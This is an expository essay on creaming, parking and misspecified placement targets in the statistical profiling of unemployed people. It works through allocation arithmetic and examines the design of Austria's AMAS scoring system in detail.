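# Creaming and misspecified objectives in algorithms that profile job seekers

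## How employment services ration help, and what creaming is

Public employment services in many countries use a score to help decide which unemployed people get training, a subsidised job or close attention from an adviser. The score estimates a person's chance of finding work, or risk of staying out of work, from the records of similar people. The number of job placements can rise without the help having made any difference, even though placements seem a natural goal for agencies that exist to get people into jobs. An agency or contractor can raise the number by first helping people who are likely to find work anyway, which researchers call creaming. The related practice of parking means giving little or no help to people who look hard to place. Researchers and auditors have looked for both practices in Austria, Poland, Australia and several other countries, and their findings are relevant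 to choosing a goal for any system that shares out scarce help.

### What the services offer, and to how few

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, pays or checks their benefits and helps them find work. Its clients are mostly the registered unemployed, whether or not they qualify for a benefit. In many countries it also serves people on other out-of-work benefits, according to *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), a survey of practice across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A caseworker is the employee who deals with a job seeker and decides, or helps decide, what help the person gets. That help includes interviews and job referrals, which are cheap, and programmes, which are expensive.

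Austria's programmes for job seekers are fairly typical. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes the four main ones. The employment service buys training from outside providers, often leading to a recognised qualification such as a school-leaving certificate. It also pays up to the full price of courses that job seekers choose on the open market. Employers who hire people who are long-term unemployed, or at risk of becoming so, can get a subsidy of up to 66.7 percent of the gross wage plus half of the non-wage costs, for at most three years. The service also funds temporary jobs in public and non-profit enterprises, normally for up to twelve months, where people with several obstacles to work get a wage, training and social support.

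Few unemployed people are in any of these programmes at a given time. Between 2013 and 2017, an average of 3.7 percent of those eligible were in training, 1.7 percent in a subsidised private job, 0.8 percent in a created job and 0.6 percent on a subsidised course. Together that is less than 7 percent, even though Eppel and colleagues count Austria among the countries that have traditionally spent heavily on such programmes. Demand has grown since. The Austrian service, the AMS (2026), counted 16.6 percent of working-age people among its clients in 2025. *Angespannte Situation erfordert Investitionen in die Arbeitsmarktpolitik*, written for the Vienna Chamber of Labour (Leidl-Krapfenbauer and Neumann, 2026), puts the average number of people unemployed or in training that year at about 394,000, up 5.5 percent from the year before, while the budget for helping them faced cuts.

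Some job seekers therefore have to go without help, whether or not the service has a method for choosing them. It can serve people in the order they turn up, within broad limits of age or time out of work. Loxha and Morgandi (2014) warn in *Profiling the Unemployed*, a World Bank review, that this is likely to produce deadweight, meaning money spent on results that would have come about without it. A wage subsidy is pure deadweight if the firm was going to hire the worker at full wage. Eppel and colleagues cite an assessment of Austrian wage subsidies for 2003 to 2006, which found that about half of the subsidised jobs would have existed without the subsidy.

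### Three ways of sorting job seekers

Some countries leave the sorting to caseworkers. In Germany, a caseworker interviews a newly unemployed person for about an hour, then classes them as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market. Those classed as hard to integrate get more intensive support.

Some employment services sort job seekers by fixed rules based on easily checked facts, such as age, schooling or months out of work. Until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders aimed to see people under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. A young person there is more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling, so the rule gave the earlier appointment to the person with the better chances. Desiere and colleagues use this case to show that such rules follow political priorities as well as need. The priority here was probably the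 European Union's promise of a job or training to every young person.

The third way to ration help is statistical profiling. Analysts fit a model to the records of past job seekers whose outcomes they know, then apply it to new clients. The model is most often a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a list of characteristics into a probability. It usually predicts long-term unemployment, which most definitions set at more than twelve months out of work, though some countries use six. The estimate describes a group. If 30 of every 100 past clients with the same recorded characteristics found work within a year, the new client's estimated chance of doing so is 30 percent, regardless of anything about her that the records leave out.

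Scores cost less than long interviews, which is much of their appeal, but it is less settled whether they are also better. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) says that countries report accuracy rates of between 60 and 86 percent for their models, and that models predict long-term unemployment much better than people do. It bases that comparison on two studies, one Swiss and one Swedish, which Desiere and colleagues interpret more cautiously. In the Swiss pilot, caseworkers underestimated the length of unemployment on average, and too many of their estimates fell between 150 and 200 days. The model made the same mistakes to a lesser degree and was right in about 60 percent of cases, but the researchers had cut off the recorded spells at 150 days and had to estimate the longer ones. In Sweden, the model identified more of the people at risk than caseworkers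 did, but it also wrongly flagged many others. When both kinds of error were counted, there was little difference between the model and the caseworkers, so "much better" is too strong for the Swedish result.

Few countries use only one method. The Dutch employment service uses a score to decide who gets an early interview, but under a fixed rule it calls everybody in after six months. In Denmark, caseworkers can choose whether to use a job seeker's score.

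### Profiling and targeting

Profiling gives each job seeker a score or a group label. Targeting is the second step, the rule that determines from this profile who gets more help, less help or a different kind of help. People often use "profiling" for both steps, which causes a good deal of confusion because the same score can support opposite policies.

Kern and colleagues give an example from Austria, where the model gave women a lower predicted chance of finding work in the short term than otherwise similar men. The same prediction would have made women more likely to get extensive support under a rule that puts people with low chances first, but could have made them less likely to get it under a rule that favours people with middling chances.

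Most countries use their scores to reach people at high risk first. The Flemish service, which replaced its age rule with a statistical model in 2018, set out to contact all new job seekers within six weeks, starting with those at highest risk. In Ireland, people aged 25 and over with a low or medium estimated chance of finding a job within twelve months get a one-to-one meeting soon after they register. Those with a high chance do not have to agree a personal plan for the first six months. American states have ranked benefit claimants since the 1990s by how likely they are to use up their entitlement, and referred people from the top of the list down until the places ran out.

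Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, contrast the Flemish practice with Austria's proposal to focus support on people with middling prospects and offer only limited support to everybody else. Eppel and colleagues call this focus unique internationally, which may be slightly overstated. Desiere and colleagues report that the United States has also moved towards the middle of the distribution by allowing states, since 2016, to serve people across a range of scores. Early warning is still the normal use of profiling, however.

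Zezulka and Genin object that nobody had given a substantial argument for treating a prediction of long-term unemployment as a guide to how well a programme works for a person. Their objection is to the Austrian plan, but it applies equally to the early warning. A person at high risk may gain a great deal from a course or nothing at all, and no one can tell which from the risk score alone. Desiere and colleagues similarly complain that, across the field, budgets usually drive targeting decisions and tests of what works for whom are often missing.

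### Creaming and parking

The placement rate is the share of people helped who are in work by a set date. The programme effect is the difference between their chance of work with the help and without it. If 100 people take a course and 70 of them have jobs six months later, the placement rate is 70 percent. If 60 of the 100 would have had jobs by then without the course, the programme effect is only 10 percentage points. Agencies and ministries fall back on placement rates in large part because they can easily get them from their records, while the effect depends on what the same people would have done without the course, which nobody observes.

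Creaming and parking both exploit the gap between the two figures. An adviser with one free place on a forklift course is creaming if she gives it to a warehouse worker who already has two interviews lined up, because he will look good in the figures. She is parking a man with a bad back and six years out of work if she keeps him on her list and offers him nothing. *Effective contracting of employment and health services* (Doyle, Nightingale and colleagues, 2024), a review for the British government, defines the terms in much the same way and treats both as behaviour of contractors whose pay depends on results.

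*Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) examines Britain's Work Programme, which served long-term unemployed people from 2011 to 2017. It quotes a subcontractor who said some firms sorted clients by traffic-light colours. Green clients came in once or twice a week and had a target date for starting work. Amber clients could expect some activity about once a fortnight, and red clients might get a phone call once a month. The subcontractor said people avoided the word parking "because it's politically incorrect, but it's happening". Carter and Whitworth point out that the practice means the state pays too much for each job that results.

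Unequal treatment alone does not show either, however. Carter and Whitworth acknowledge that any kind of provider may be unable to do much about a client's poor health or a local lack of jobs. Withholding an expensive course from someone is also sensible rationing if the service has good evidence that the course would not help them, but the case is harder to judge if the service only assumes this.

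A contractor that parks people is working against the purpose of its contract. But when a public agency writes the unequal treatment into its own targeting rule, a caseworker who follows the rule is carrying out policy, and the question is whether that policy has a sound basis.

### Where a placement goal can enter

A goal of placing people in jobs can get into a system of this kind at three points:

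1. In the outcome that the score predicts. Australia and Italy predict unemployment of twelve months or more, Ireland predicts a move into work within twelve months, and the American states predict that a claimant will use up 26 weeks of benefit. None of these is an estimate of what help would change. New Zealand has a model that comes closer, since it estimates how much a case-management service would alter a person's lifetime cost in benefits and staff time, though it counts the difference in money.
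2. In the rule that links the score to help. Here the agency decides whether a low chance of work brings a person more support or less.
3. In the measure by which the state judges and pays offices or contractors. Under the Work Programme over 90 percent of payments depended on job outcomes, while two American programmes that Doyle and colleagues reviewed tied 30 percent to them.

What to predict, whom to help and how to pay contractors are separate choices, and a good choice on one does not make up for a bad choice on another. A government can predict long-term unemployment and direct the most help to those at highest risk, but if it then pays its contractors a flat sum for each person placed, they will have a reason to cream. Similarly, a score that predicts job-finding becomes part of a placement goal only when an agency directs help towards the people with higher scores or rewards its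 staff for their results.

### The three main cases

In Austria the AMS had a research institute build a scoring system, the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), which the press calls the AMS algorithm. It was meant to sort people into segments with a high, medium or low chance of work, with the expensive programmes going mainly to the medium segment. The worry is about the low segment, but this is not creaming in the textbook sense, because people with the best prospects would also have got less help. The AMS began testing AMAS in November 2018 and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2021, but the data protection authority stopped it, and as of January 2025 it had not gone into operation. A court lifted the ban in September 2025, but the news site VOL.AT reported in *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the AMS had deleted the system's data in 2020 and would not revive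 the project. The Austrian evidence is therefore about a detailed plan and its probable effects.

The Polish and Australian systems, by contrast, were in full national use. Poland gave unemployed people points for their personal circumstances and their answers to a questionnaire, and used the points to assign each person to one of three assistance profiles. The profile determined what help the person could be offered. Kern and colleagues list the Polish system as statistical, but Desiere and colleagues class it as an unusually complicated system of fixed rules.

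Australia has contracted out all its employment services since 1998. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument (JSCI), a points score of disadvantage in the labour market, helps decide both the level of service a person gets and how much a contractor earns for getting that person into work.

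## What a placement target tells an allocator to do

Suppose an employment service has 100 places on a programme and 300 clients who could use one. The allocator, who may be a caseworker, a contractor or the official who writes the targeting rule, has to choose among them, and the choice will depend on what the service counts as success. Simple algebra shows which clients the allocator would choose under a placement target, and when that target does no harm.

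### Chances with and without help

Let x stand for everything the service has on record about a person, such as age, schooling, past jobs and months out of work. Write p0(x) for the chance that someone with this record is in work by a set date without the programme, and p1(x) for the chance with it. The programme effect is then

effect(x) = p1(x) − p0(x)

The placement rate is the average of p1 over the people who got help. Since p1 is p0 plus the effect, the rate has two parts:

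placement rate = average p0 of those helped + average effect on those helped

An allocator can raise the placement rate by making the programme work better or by choosing people with a higher p0, the chance of finding a job without help. Choosing is usually easier because p0 differs widely between clients, whereas programmes across the OECD have positive but small effects, according to the evaluations that Zezulka and Genin cite.

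Total employment among the 300, by contrast, is the sum of everybody's p0 plus the sum of the effects on those who got places. The first sum is the same whoever gets the places, so the allocator can add the most jobs only by picking the people with the largest effects. Rambjer (2025) derives this result in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a study of caseworkers in the Swedish employment service, on the stated assumption that helping one person does not change another's chances. If a newly trained applicant takes a job that another client would have got, the assumption fails and the true gain is smaller than the sum of the effects.

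### Five rules for the same hundred places

There are at least five rules the allocator could follow:

1. Serve the people with the highest p1. A raw placement rate rewards this rule.
2. Serve the people with the lowest p0, who are at greatest risk of staying unemployed. Most countries that use profiling do something like this.
3. Serve a middle band of p0 and leave out both ends, as the Austrian service planned to do with its expensive programmes.
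4. Serve the people with the largest effect, p1 − p0.
5. Serve the people with the largest weighted effect, w × (p1 − p0), where the weight w is higher for people who are worse off.

In this example, the 300 clients fall into three equal groups. Their chances of finding work are 70, 40 and 15 percent without help, and 75, 50 and 30 percent with the programme. Without the programme, 125 of the 300 would find work.

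If the allocator gives all 100 places to the 70 percent group, the service reports a placement rate of 75 percent, but 70 of the 75 placements are deadweight and the programme adds only 5 jobs. Serving the 40 percent group gives a rate of 50 percent and adds 10 jobs, and serving the 15 percent group gives a rate of 30 percent and adds 15. Ranking the groups by placement rate therefore reverses their ranking by jobs added. The 15 percent group would have the higher placement rate only if the programme raised its chances by over 55 percentage points more than it raised those of the 70 percent group, because that is the gap between the two groups' chances without help.

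Counting only the people who got help causes much of the problem. If the ministry counted all 300 clients, it would find 130, 135 or 140 in work, depending on which group the allocator had served, and would rank the three choices correctly. But the best and worst choices differ by only 10 jobs in 300, a difference that one factory closure could hide. An office that can influence who stays on its register could also raise the figure without helping anybody.

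These numbers are invented, and which group gains most depends on them. Suppose the programme is a course that assumes some recent work experience. It still raises the 70 percent group to 75 percent, but it raises the 40 percent group to 58 percent and the 15 percent group only to 21 percent. The middle group now gains most, at 18 percentage points.

| Rule | Group served, first numbers | Jobs added | Group served, second numbers | Jobs added |
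|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p1 | 70 percent | 5 | 70 percent | 5 |
| Lowest p0 | 15 percent | 15 | 15 percent | 6 |
| Middle band of p0 | 40 percent | 10 | 40 percent | 18 |
| Largest effect | 15 percent | 15 | 40 percent | 18 |
| Largest weighted effect | 15 percent | 15 | 40 percent, unless a job for the 15 percent group counts more than three times as much | 18 (otherwise 6) |

Under the second set of numbers, an agency that puts the highest risk first gives up 12 jobs compared with one that serves the middle. Creaming could even be efficient. If the programme raised the 70 percent group to 90 percent and the other groups gained as much as in the first set of numbers, the allocator who chased placements would also add the most jobs. This is plausible, since Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that creaming made little difference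 to efficiency in a large American training programme. Which group gains most depends on the programme and can't be determined from p0 or p1 alone.

### When the rules agree

Ranking people by risk and ranking them by effect give the same list if the effect falls steadily as p0 rises. This is nearly automatic in some fields, such as Rambjer's example of detention before trial. A detained defendant cannot commit a new crime outside, so detention prevents the most crime among those most likely to commit one. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the example of an umbrella. Someone who knows whether it will rain knows whether to take one, because its effect is not in doubt. They contrast this with a doctor deciding on a drug, who has to know how the patient would do with and without it. A training course is more like the drug,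 because a job seeker's risk alone doesn't show how much the course would help.

Allocating services by risk rather than by effect loses no jobs if the effect is the same for everybody. Berger, Black and Smith (2000), in *Evaluating Profiling as a Means of Allocating Government Services*, found roughly this in Kentucky, where the effect of re-employment services did not seem to vary with how long a claimant was likely to draw benefit. They concluded that giving priority to claimants with the longest expected claims did nothing for efficiency, though it might serve equity. The finding also means that the state could favour the people with the worst prospects without losing any jobs.

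The highest-p1 rule matches the largest-effect rule when people with better chances also gain more. The middle-band rule matches it when the effect peaks for people with middling chances and the agency sets its two cut-offs around that peak.

An agency may care about both need and effect, and there is more than one way to combine them. Rambjer gives each placement on a programme a payoff of

α(1 − p0) + (1 − α)(p1 − p0)

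where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a person's risk of staying unemployed. At α = 1 only risk counts and at α = 0 only effect. Rambjer's main proposition is that, for any α in between, ranking people by risk maximises the payoff at every cut-off if and only if the effect falls as p0 rises. The "if" is right, but the "only if" is too strong. With α at one half, the risk ranking stays the best one as long as each extra point of p0 brings less than one extra point of effect. In the second set of numbers the 40 percent group gains three times as much as the 15 percent group, yet its payoff is 39 against 45.5, so the 15 percent group still gets the places.

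Because the formula adds need to effect, the 15 percent group would still have a payoff of 42.5 and come first even if the course did nothing for them. Rambjer justifies the risk term by saying that taking part may have benefits that do not soon lead to a job, such as new skills, and that these are greater for people at higher risk. That may be true of some programmes, but an agency that adopts the formula should have evidence for it. Multiplying the effect by a weight avoids the problem, because a place that has no effect then scores zero, however poor the person's prospects. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, describe a similar compromise, in which the service uses profiling to find the people most in need and then estimates effects to find a programme that would benefit them.

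### Why agencies fall back on risk

The largest-effect rules are hard to put into practice. An agency can estimate p0 from its existing records, but to estimate effects it needs a randomised trial, or records detailed enough to make the people who got help comparable with those who did not. Körtner and Bonoli report that Canada, the United States and Switzerland each built a system that recommended programmes by their expected results, and that all three discontinued it. The Canadian models often recommended the same programme for most clients, and recommendations differed greatly between models.

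Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials to compare choosing people by risk with choosing them by predicted effect. In one of these, a trial of an American job training programme, the estimated effect on income was about the same at every level of risk. With the data the trials had collected, choosing by predicted effect clearly beat choosing by risk only in a trial of school class sizes. When the researchers let the model see part of the outcomes in advance, which no real agency could do, choosing by effect won in all five trials. It still won when a person three-quarters of the way up the risk ranking counted twice as much as a person a quarter of the way up. The case for choosing by effect is therefore strong in principle, but a service with limited data may gain little from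 it. Choosing by risk tended to do better than allocating places at random, although the margins of error overlapped.

Even p0 is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues point out that most models learn from all past clients, including those who had help. If 40 percent of the 15 percent group had been on the programme in earlier years, the records would show 21 percent of the group in work, because some of them owed their jobs to the programme. If the service then cut the programme for this group, the score would overstate how well its members do without it. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) raise the opposite worry, that people with a high-risk label may resemble past clients whose programmes did not work. Their low score would then partly reflect bad programmes and would not prove that nothing helps them.

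### How staff respond, and what adjusted targets can fix

Incentive theory gives a general reason to expect problems with a raw placement rate. Managers can count only some parts of a caseworker's job, and if they reward those parts, a sensible caseworker will spend more time on them and less on the rest. For example, finding a job for a client who is nearly ready for one shows up in the figures within weeks, while persuading a man who has been out of work for six years to see a doctor about his back may not show up at all.

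Körtner and Bonoli cite an early observation of this by the sociologist Peter Blau, retold by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. When an employment service began to judge its work by the placement rate, staff favoured clients who were easier to place at the expense of those who were harder to place. They also describe a pilot in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where caseworkers received a score that was meant to free up time for people with poor chances. Instead, the caseworkers put more effort into clients whom the tool had classed as easy to place. Körtner and Bonoli suggest that placement measures could explain this, but also that caseworkers may have feared blame if a client with a good forecast stayed unemployed. Either motive would produce the same behaviour, so the pilot alone is weak evidence that placement measures caused it.

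The usual remedy is to adjust the target for the kind of clients an office or contractor serves. An analyst works out an expected placement rate for each combination of recorded traits, and the office gets credit only for the difference:

credit = actual placement rate − expected rate for clients with record x

The result depends on where the expected rate comes from. If the analyst takes it from past participants, it is an estimate of p1. In the first set of numbers, the expected rates are then 75, 50 and 30 percent, and an office of ordinary quality earns a credit of zero whichever group it serves. This removes the reward for creaming between groups, but it gives the office no reason to prefer the 15 percent group, which the programme helps most. If the analyst can instead estimate p0 from comparable people who had no help, the credits are 5, 10 and 15 points, and the office earns most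 by serving the group with the largest effect. This version is much harder to produce, for the same reasons that effects are hard to estimate.

A weakness of both versions is that they correct only for x, the traits on record, while a caseworker who meets the client knows more. Rambjer separates the recorded traits from what only the caseworker can see, such as motivation, search ability and the client's own preferences. Suppose the 15 percent group contains 50 people whom a caseworker would recognise as fairly good prospects, with a 25 percent chance of finding work without the programme and 35 percent with it. The other 50 have a 5 percent chance without it and 25 percent with it. The averages are still 15 and 30 percent, so the analyst sees one uniform group.

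The adjustment stops creaming between groups but not within them. An office that fills its 50 places with the good bets gets 35 percent of them into work, beats the expected rate of 30 percent by 5 points, and adds 5 jobs. An office that picks the others gets 25 percent into work, misses the target by 5 points, and adds 10 jobs. Setting the expected rate at p0, here 15 percent, still favours the good bets, who earn the office 20 points of credit, compared with 10 for the others.

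Recording more traits would narrow the gap between what the analyst and the caseworker know. It would also give an office a reason to record as many disadvantages as it can, because each one lowers the expected rate. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed American performance systems and found that they had produced creaming but had failed to push staff towards larger programme effects.

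### Four faults in an objective

An objective is misspecified when an agency can meet it without achieving the purpose behind it. A placement target can be misspecified in four separate ways, and an agency that fixes one may still have the other three.

The most basic fault is aiming at the wrong quantity. If the purpose is to get more people into work than would have got there anyway, maximising p1 is the wrong objective, and so is selecting for a low p0. Risk ranking usually escapes this criticism because it looks generous, but in the second set of numbers it adds only a third as many jobs as the best rule.

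An objective can also count the right quantity but give no weight to need. The largest-effect rule values an added job equally whether the person would otherwise have been out of work for three months or three years. Few people who run employment services think these are equal. *Profiling UI Claimants to Allocate Reemployment Services* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) reports two reasons the US Department of Labor gave for putting high-risk claimants first. One is need, because these claimants face the highest barriers to work. The other is that the state saves on benefits if services get them into jobs sooner. Black and colleagues describe both as equity arguments, but the second is about money, and whether it favours these claimants over others depends on how many weeks of benefit the services save in each group.

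A third fault is that the horizon is too short. Both p0 and p1 refer to a set date, and the ranking can change with the date. Six months after the start of a year-long course leading to a trade qualification, perhaps 5 percent of participants are in work, compared with 10 percent of similar people who kept looking for jobs. Three years later the figures might be 45 and 25 percent. The course's effect is minus 5 percentage points at the first date and plus 20 at the second. An allocator whose results are due at six months will avoid the course and buy short job-search workshops instead. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith warn in their later formal model of performance incentives that a measure of this kind may be only loosely related to long-run benefits, or may even conflict with them.

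The fourth problem is leaving out costs. The example so far has treated every place as costing the same. Suppose instead that each person in the 70 percent group needs only a 1,000 euro refresher course to gain 5 points, while each person in the 15 percent group needs a 6,000 euro programme to gain 15. An added job then costs 20,000 euros in the 70 percent group and 40,000 in the 15 percent group. With 600,000 euros, the agency could serve all of the 15 percent group and add 15 jobs. It could also serve the whole 70 percent group for 100,000 euros, spend the rest on 83 people from the 15 percent group, and add about 17 jobs. When money is the limit, an agency that wants to add the most jobs has to rank people by effect per euro. It should then also count savings on benefits, which will often favour people who would otherwise have been unemployed for years.

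### The argument for the middle group

Medical triage sorts patients by whether treatment would change their outcome. Some will recover without treatment and some will die despite it, so a doctor with too few beds gives the beds to the patients in between. The Austrian service's plan for its three segments follows this logic. According to Eppel and colleagues, the service believed that most people with high chances would find work quickly anyway, and that those with low chances were too far from the labour market to benefit as much as the middle group.

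Part of this argument is arithmetic, since a chance of work cannot exceed 100 percent and the effect can therefore never be larger than 1 − p0. A person who already has a 95 percent chance of work can gain at most 5 percentage points from any programme. Spending little on people with the very highest chances is sound on almost any view, and a service that spent heavily on them would be creaming.

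People with very low chances of finding work have plenty of room for improvement, so any argument that programmes help them little has to rest on how programmes work. These people often have several obstacles, such as poor health, debts, no childcare and a long gap in their work history. A course may remove one of these without making the person more likely to find work. For example, a forklift licence won't help someone whose bad back rules out warehouse work.

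A simple model gives this idea some mathematical support. Suppose a programme multiplies everyone's odds of finding work (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of not finding it) by 1.8. A person with a 5 percent chance then gains less than 4 percentage points, one with 15 percent gains about 9, one with 40 percent about 15, and one with 70 percent about 11. If p0 is a person's chance without the programme, a small proportional increase in the odds raises that chance by an amount roughly proportional to p0 × (1 − p0), which is greatest at 50 percent and shrinks towards both ends. Logistic regression, the most common profiling method, uses the same odds scale, so the assumption would not look strange to the people who design these systems.

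The argument is also moral, because every place that goes to someone it cannot help is refused to someone it could have helped, who may also be poor and badly in need of work. If targeting adds more jobs, the savings can pay for more places, a possibility Liu and colleagues raise for the American benefit system. Being selected for a programme is also not always good for the job seeker. Körtner and Bonoli note that a high-risk label can bring heavier demands, and that employers may think less of people who have been through many programmes. An agency that repeatedly sent people with the poorest prospects on courses that didn't help them would be treating them badly as well as wasting money.

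The weak point is the assumption that the programme gives everyone the same push. A basic skills course helps most when people lack those skills, and a wage subsidy may matter most to a worker whom employers would otherwise reject immediately. If the push is larger for people with low chances, the peak in gains moves down the scale and may no longer be in the middle. Under the odds model, the first set of numbers had the 15 percent group's odds multiplied by about 2.4 and the 40 percent group's by only 1.5. The algebra gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other. Even where the middle group gains most on average, a band of p0 is a crude proxy for the programme's effect, because people with the same chance of work can need very different things.

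### Putting efficiency first as a policy choice

A government may openly decide to seek the most added jobs for its money and give no extra weight to people who are worse off. In Rambjer's formula, this means setting α = 0. Many people would find this choice harsh, but it is a political decision about what the programmes are for, and an agency that carries it out competently has not misspecified its objective. Berger and colleagues ask for this kind of clarity, so that everyone knows whether a system is meant to serve equity or efficiency before judging its results.

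Zezulka and Genin use "doves" for those who direct help to the people at highest risk and "hawks" for those who withhold it from them on grounds of efficiency. The two camps disagree partly about values, but the hawks' policy also depends on the factual assumption that people at high risk gain less from the programmes than the people who would get the places instead. The policy works as its supporters claim only if this is true. Otherwise the agency does worse by its own measure, getting fewer people into jobs, and moves help away from the people who need it most.

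The evidence so far goes against the premise. Eppel and colleagues found that Austrian wage subsidies and created jobs did more for people with low chances than for those with middling ones, and in Zezulka and Genin's simulation on Swiss data the hawkish policy was no more efficient than the dovish one. An agency could still prefer the middle group for other reasons, such as a belief that those people have earned another chance, but it would have to defend that preference as a moral judgement. Liu and colleagues make the same demand of courts that give riskier defendants closer supervision, and say that the designers of such systems should not present a moral choice as a matter of efficiency.

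## Austria: what the published design documents show

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, based a detailed plan on the argument for the middle group, and much of that plan is public. Synthesis Forschung, the research institute that built AMAS, described the system's method in October 2018. Over the next year and a half, the AMS answered written questions from the Ombud for Equal Treatment and from epicenter.works, a digital rights group. It also prepared a script and training slides for its caseworkers. These documents cover how AMAS would sort people, what the AMS would offer each group and what it hoped to gain.

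### From thirteen characteristics to a score

AMAS sorted people by 13 characteristics. Seven were personal: sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties and type of occupation. Four described the four years before the person registered: whether they had worked at least 75 percent of the time, in how many of those years they had been registered as unemployed, whether any spell had lasted 180 days or more, and what kind of programme they had been on. The other two were the state of the local labour market and the length of the current spell.

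The algorithm used coarse categories, with three age groups, three citizenship groups (Austria, the rest of the EU, everywhere else) and only two occupational groups, production and services. Care duties counted only for women. In *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to the ombud, AMS chairman Herbert Buchinger explained that these duties had affected women's chances of work in the data but not men's.

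Each combination of characteristics, except the length of the current spell, formed a cell. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) gives 81,000 possible cells. The multiplication printed there comes to 108,000, but 81,000 is right if only women are further divided by care duties. A client's score was the share of past clients in the same cell who had found enough work.

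Most cells held few people or none. In *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, the slides for training caseworkers, Marte-Huainigg (2020) counted about 30,500 occupied cells, of which about 7,700 had more than ten past cases. In a cell of 12, one more person finding work raises the score by over 8 percentage points. According to Eppel and colleagues, AMAS dealt with this by dropping characteristics one after another until the group was large enough. Two clients' scores could therefore look equally exact even though one was based on fewer characteristics.

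AMAS had one version for people with four unbroken years of records and three others for young people, recent immigrants and anyone else with gaps in their records, such as some parents returning to work. An immigrant with two years of Austrian insurance records, for example, had none for the two years before that, and Holl and colleagues reasoned that the model could not take into account whether such a person had been working then. Each of the four versions had separate versions for 12 points in a spell of unemployment, from the first day to the 48th month, and for each of the two outcomes being predicted, which made 96 in total.

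### The cut-offs

The AMS chose the two outcomes and used them to define three segments:

- High: at least a 66 percent chance of three months' unsubsidised work within the next seven months.
- Low: less than a 25 percent chance of six months' unsubsidised work within the next 24 months.
- Medium: everybody else.

Part-time jobs counted as employment if they carried full social insurance. The medium segment was very wide, because it could include one person with a 26 percent chance of six months' work within two years and another with a 65 percent chance of three months' work within seven months.

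Buchinger told the ombud that the AMS had tried other cut-offs. Forecasts were most reliable near the top and bottom of the scale and least reliable towards the middle, so the AMS chose cut-offs that put doubtful cases in the medium segment. This was a sensible way to protect people from a wrong label, but it defined the medium segment by the reliability of the forecasts, which has no connection with where programmes work best.

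A few fixed rules overrode the score. Anyone with a firm job offer went into the high segment. Everyone under 18 went into the medium segment, because Austrian law requires them to be in education or training. People aged 18 to 24 could not be in the low segment, since the state guarantees training up to 25.

AMAS recalculated the scores every month, but a client's segment stayed fixed during a course. Holl and colleagues report that, among people with complete records, the share in the low segment rose from 4 percent at the start of a spell of unemployment to 45 percent after 12 months and 65 percent after 24 months. People with incomplete records started in a worse position. In Vienna, 29 percent of them were in the low segment from the first day, and almost none were in the high segment.

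### The published regression

Holl and colleagues also published a logistic regression with all its coefficients. It predicts the short-term outcome at the start of a spell for people with complete records. Each characteristic adds something to a sum s or takes something away, and a standard formula turns the sum into a chance of work:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The sum starts at 0.10, which gives a 52 percent chance for the reference group. This group is Austrian men under 30 with only compulsory schooling, no health impairment and no care duties, who do service work in the districts with the best labour markets. They have worked at least three-quarters of the past four years and were never registered as unemployed in that time. The table shows how the chance changes when one characteristic changes, except in the row on care duties, where sex also changes.

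| Characteristic | Coefficient | Chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49 percent |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45 percent |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49 percent |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35 percent |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56 percent |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51 percent |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36 percent |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59 percent |
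| Worked less than 75 percent of the past four years | −0.74 | 35 percent |

Older age and poor health lower the sum far more than sex or citizenship. Having registered as unemployed in one of the past four years raises it by 0.65, and in three or four of them by 1.98, presumably because many of these people are seasonal workers who soon go back to their jobs. Having been on a training course lowers it by 0.21. The AMS sends people on courses when they are struggling to find work, so this does not mean the course did harm. Marte-Huainigg reminded caseworkers that the model relies on correlations, not causes.

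The training slides include an example that can be put through the regression. The client is a 42-year-old Austrian electrical technician in Salzburg, with higher schooling and no health impairment, who has been out of work for between nine and twelve months. In the four years before that he worked less than 75 percent of the time, was registered as unemployed in one year, had a spell of at least 180 days and took a training course. His district is in the best group. The sum is

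0.10 − 0.13 (age) + 0.01 (schooling) + 0.17 (production job) − 0.74 (little work) + 0.65 (registered in one year) − 0.80 (long spell) − 0.21 (training) = −0.95

which gives a 28 percent chance of three months' work within seven. The slides give his actual AMAS scores as 25 percent for the short-term outcome and 36 percent for the long-term one. He was in the medium segment because his long-term chance was above 25 percent. The two short-term figures are close, although the regression describes the start of a spell and he was most of a year into his.

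The regression only illustrated the method. Holl and colleagues present it as a sample, and Eppel and colleagues state that AMAS used the observed shares in the cells instead. Buchinger's letter still described a regression, however, which helps explain why critics took the published coefficients for the system itself. The difference matters for the argument about women because the regression subtracts the same 0.14 for every woman, whatever else is true of her, while with cells the gap between men and women can vary from one cell to the next and even reverse. Deleting the minus 0.14 would not have removed sex from AMAS, because sex helped to define the cells.

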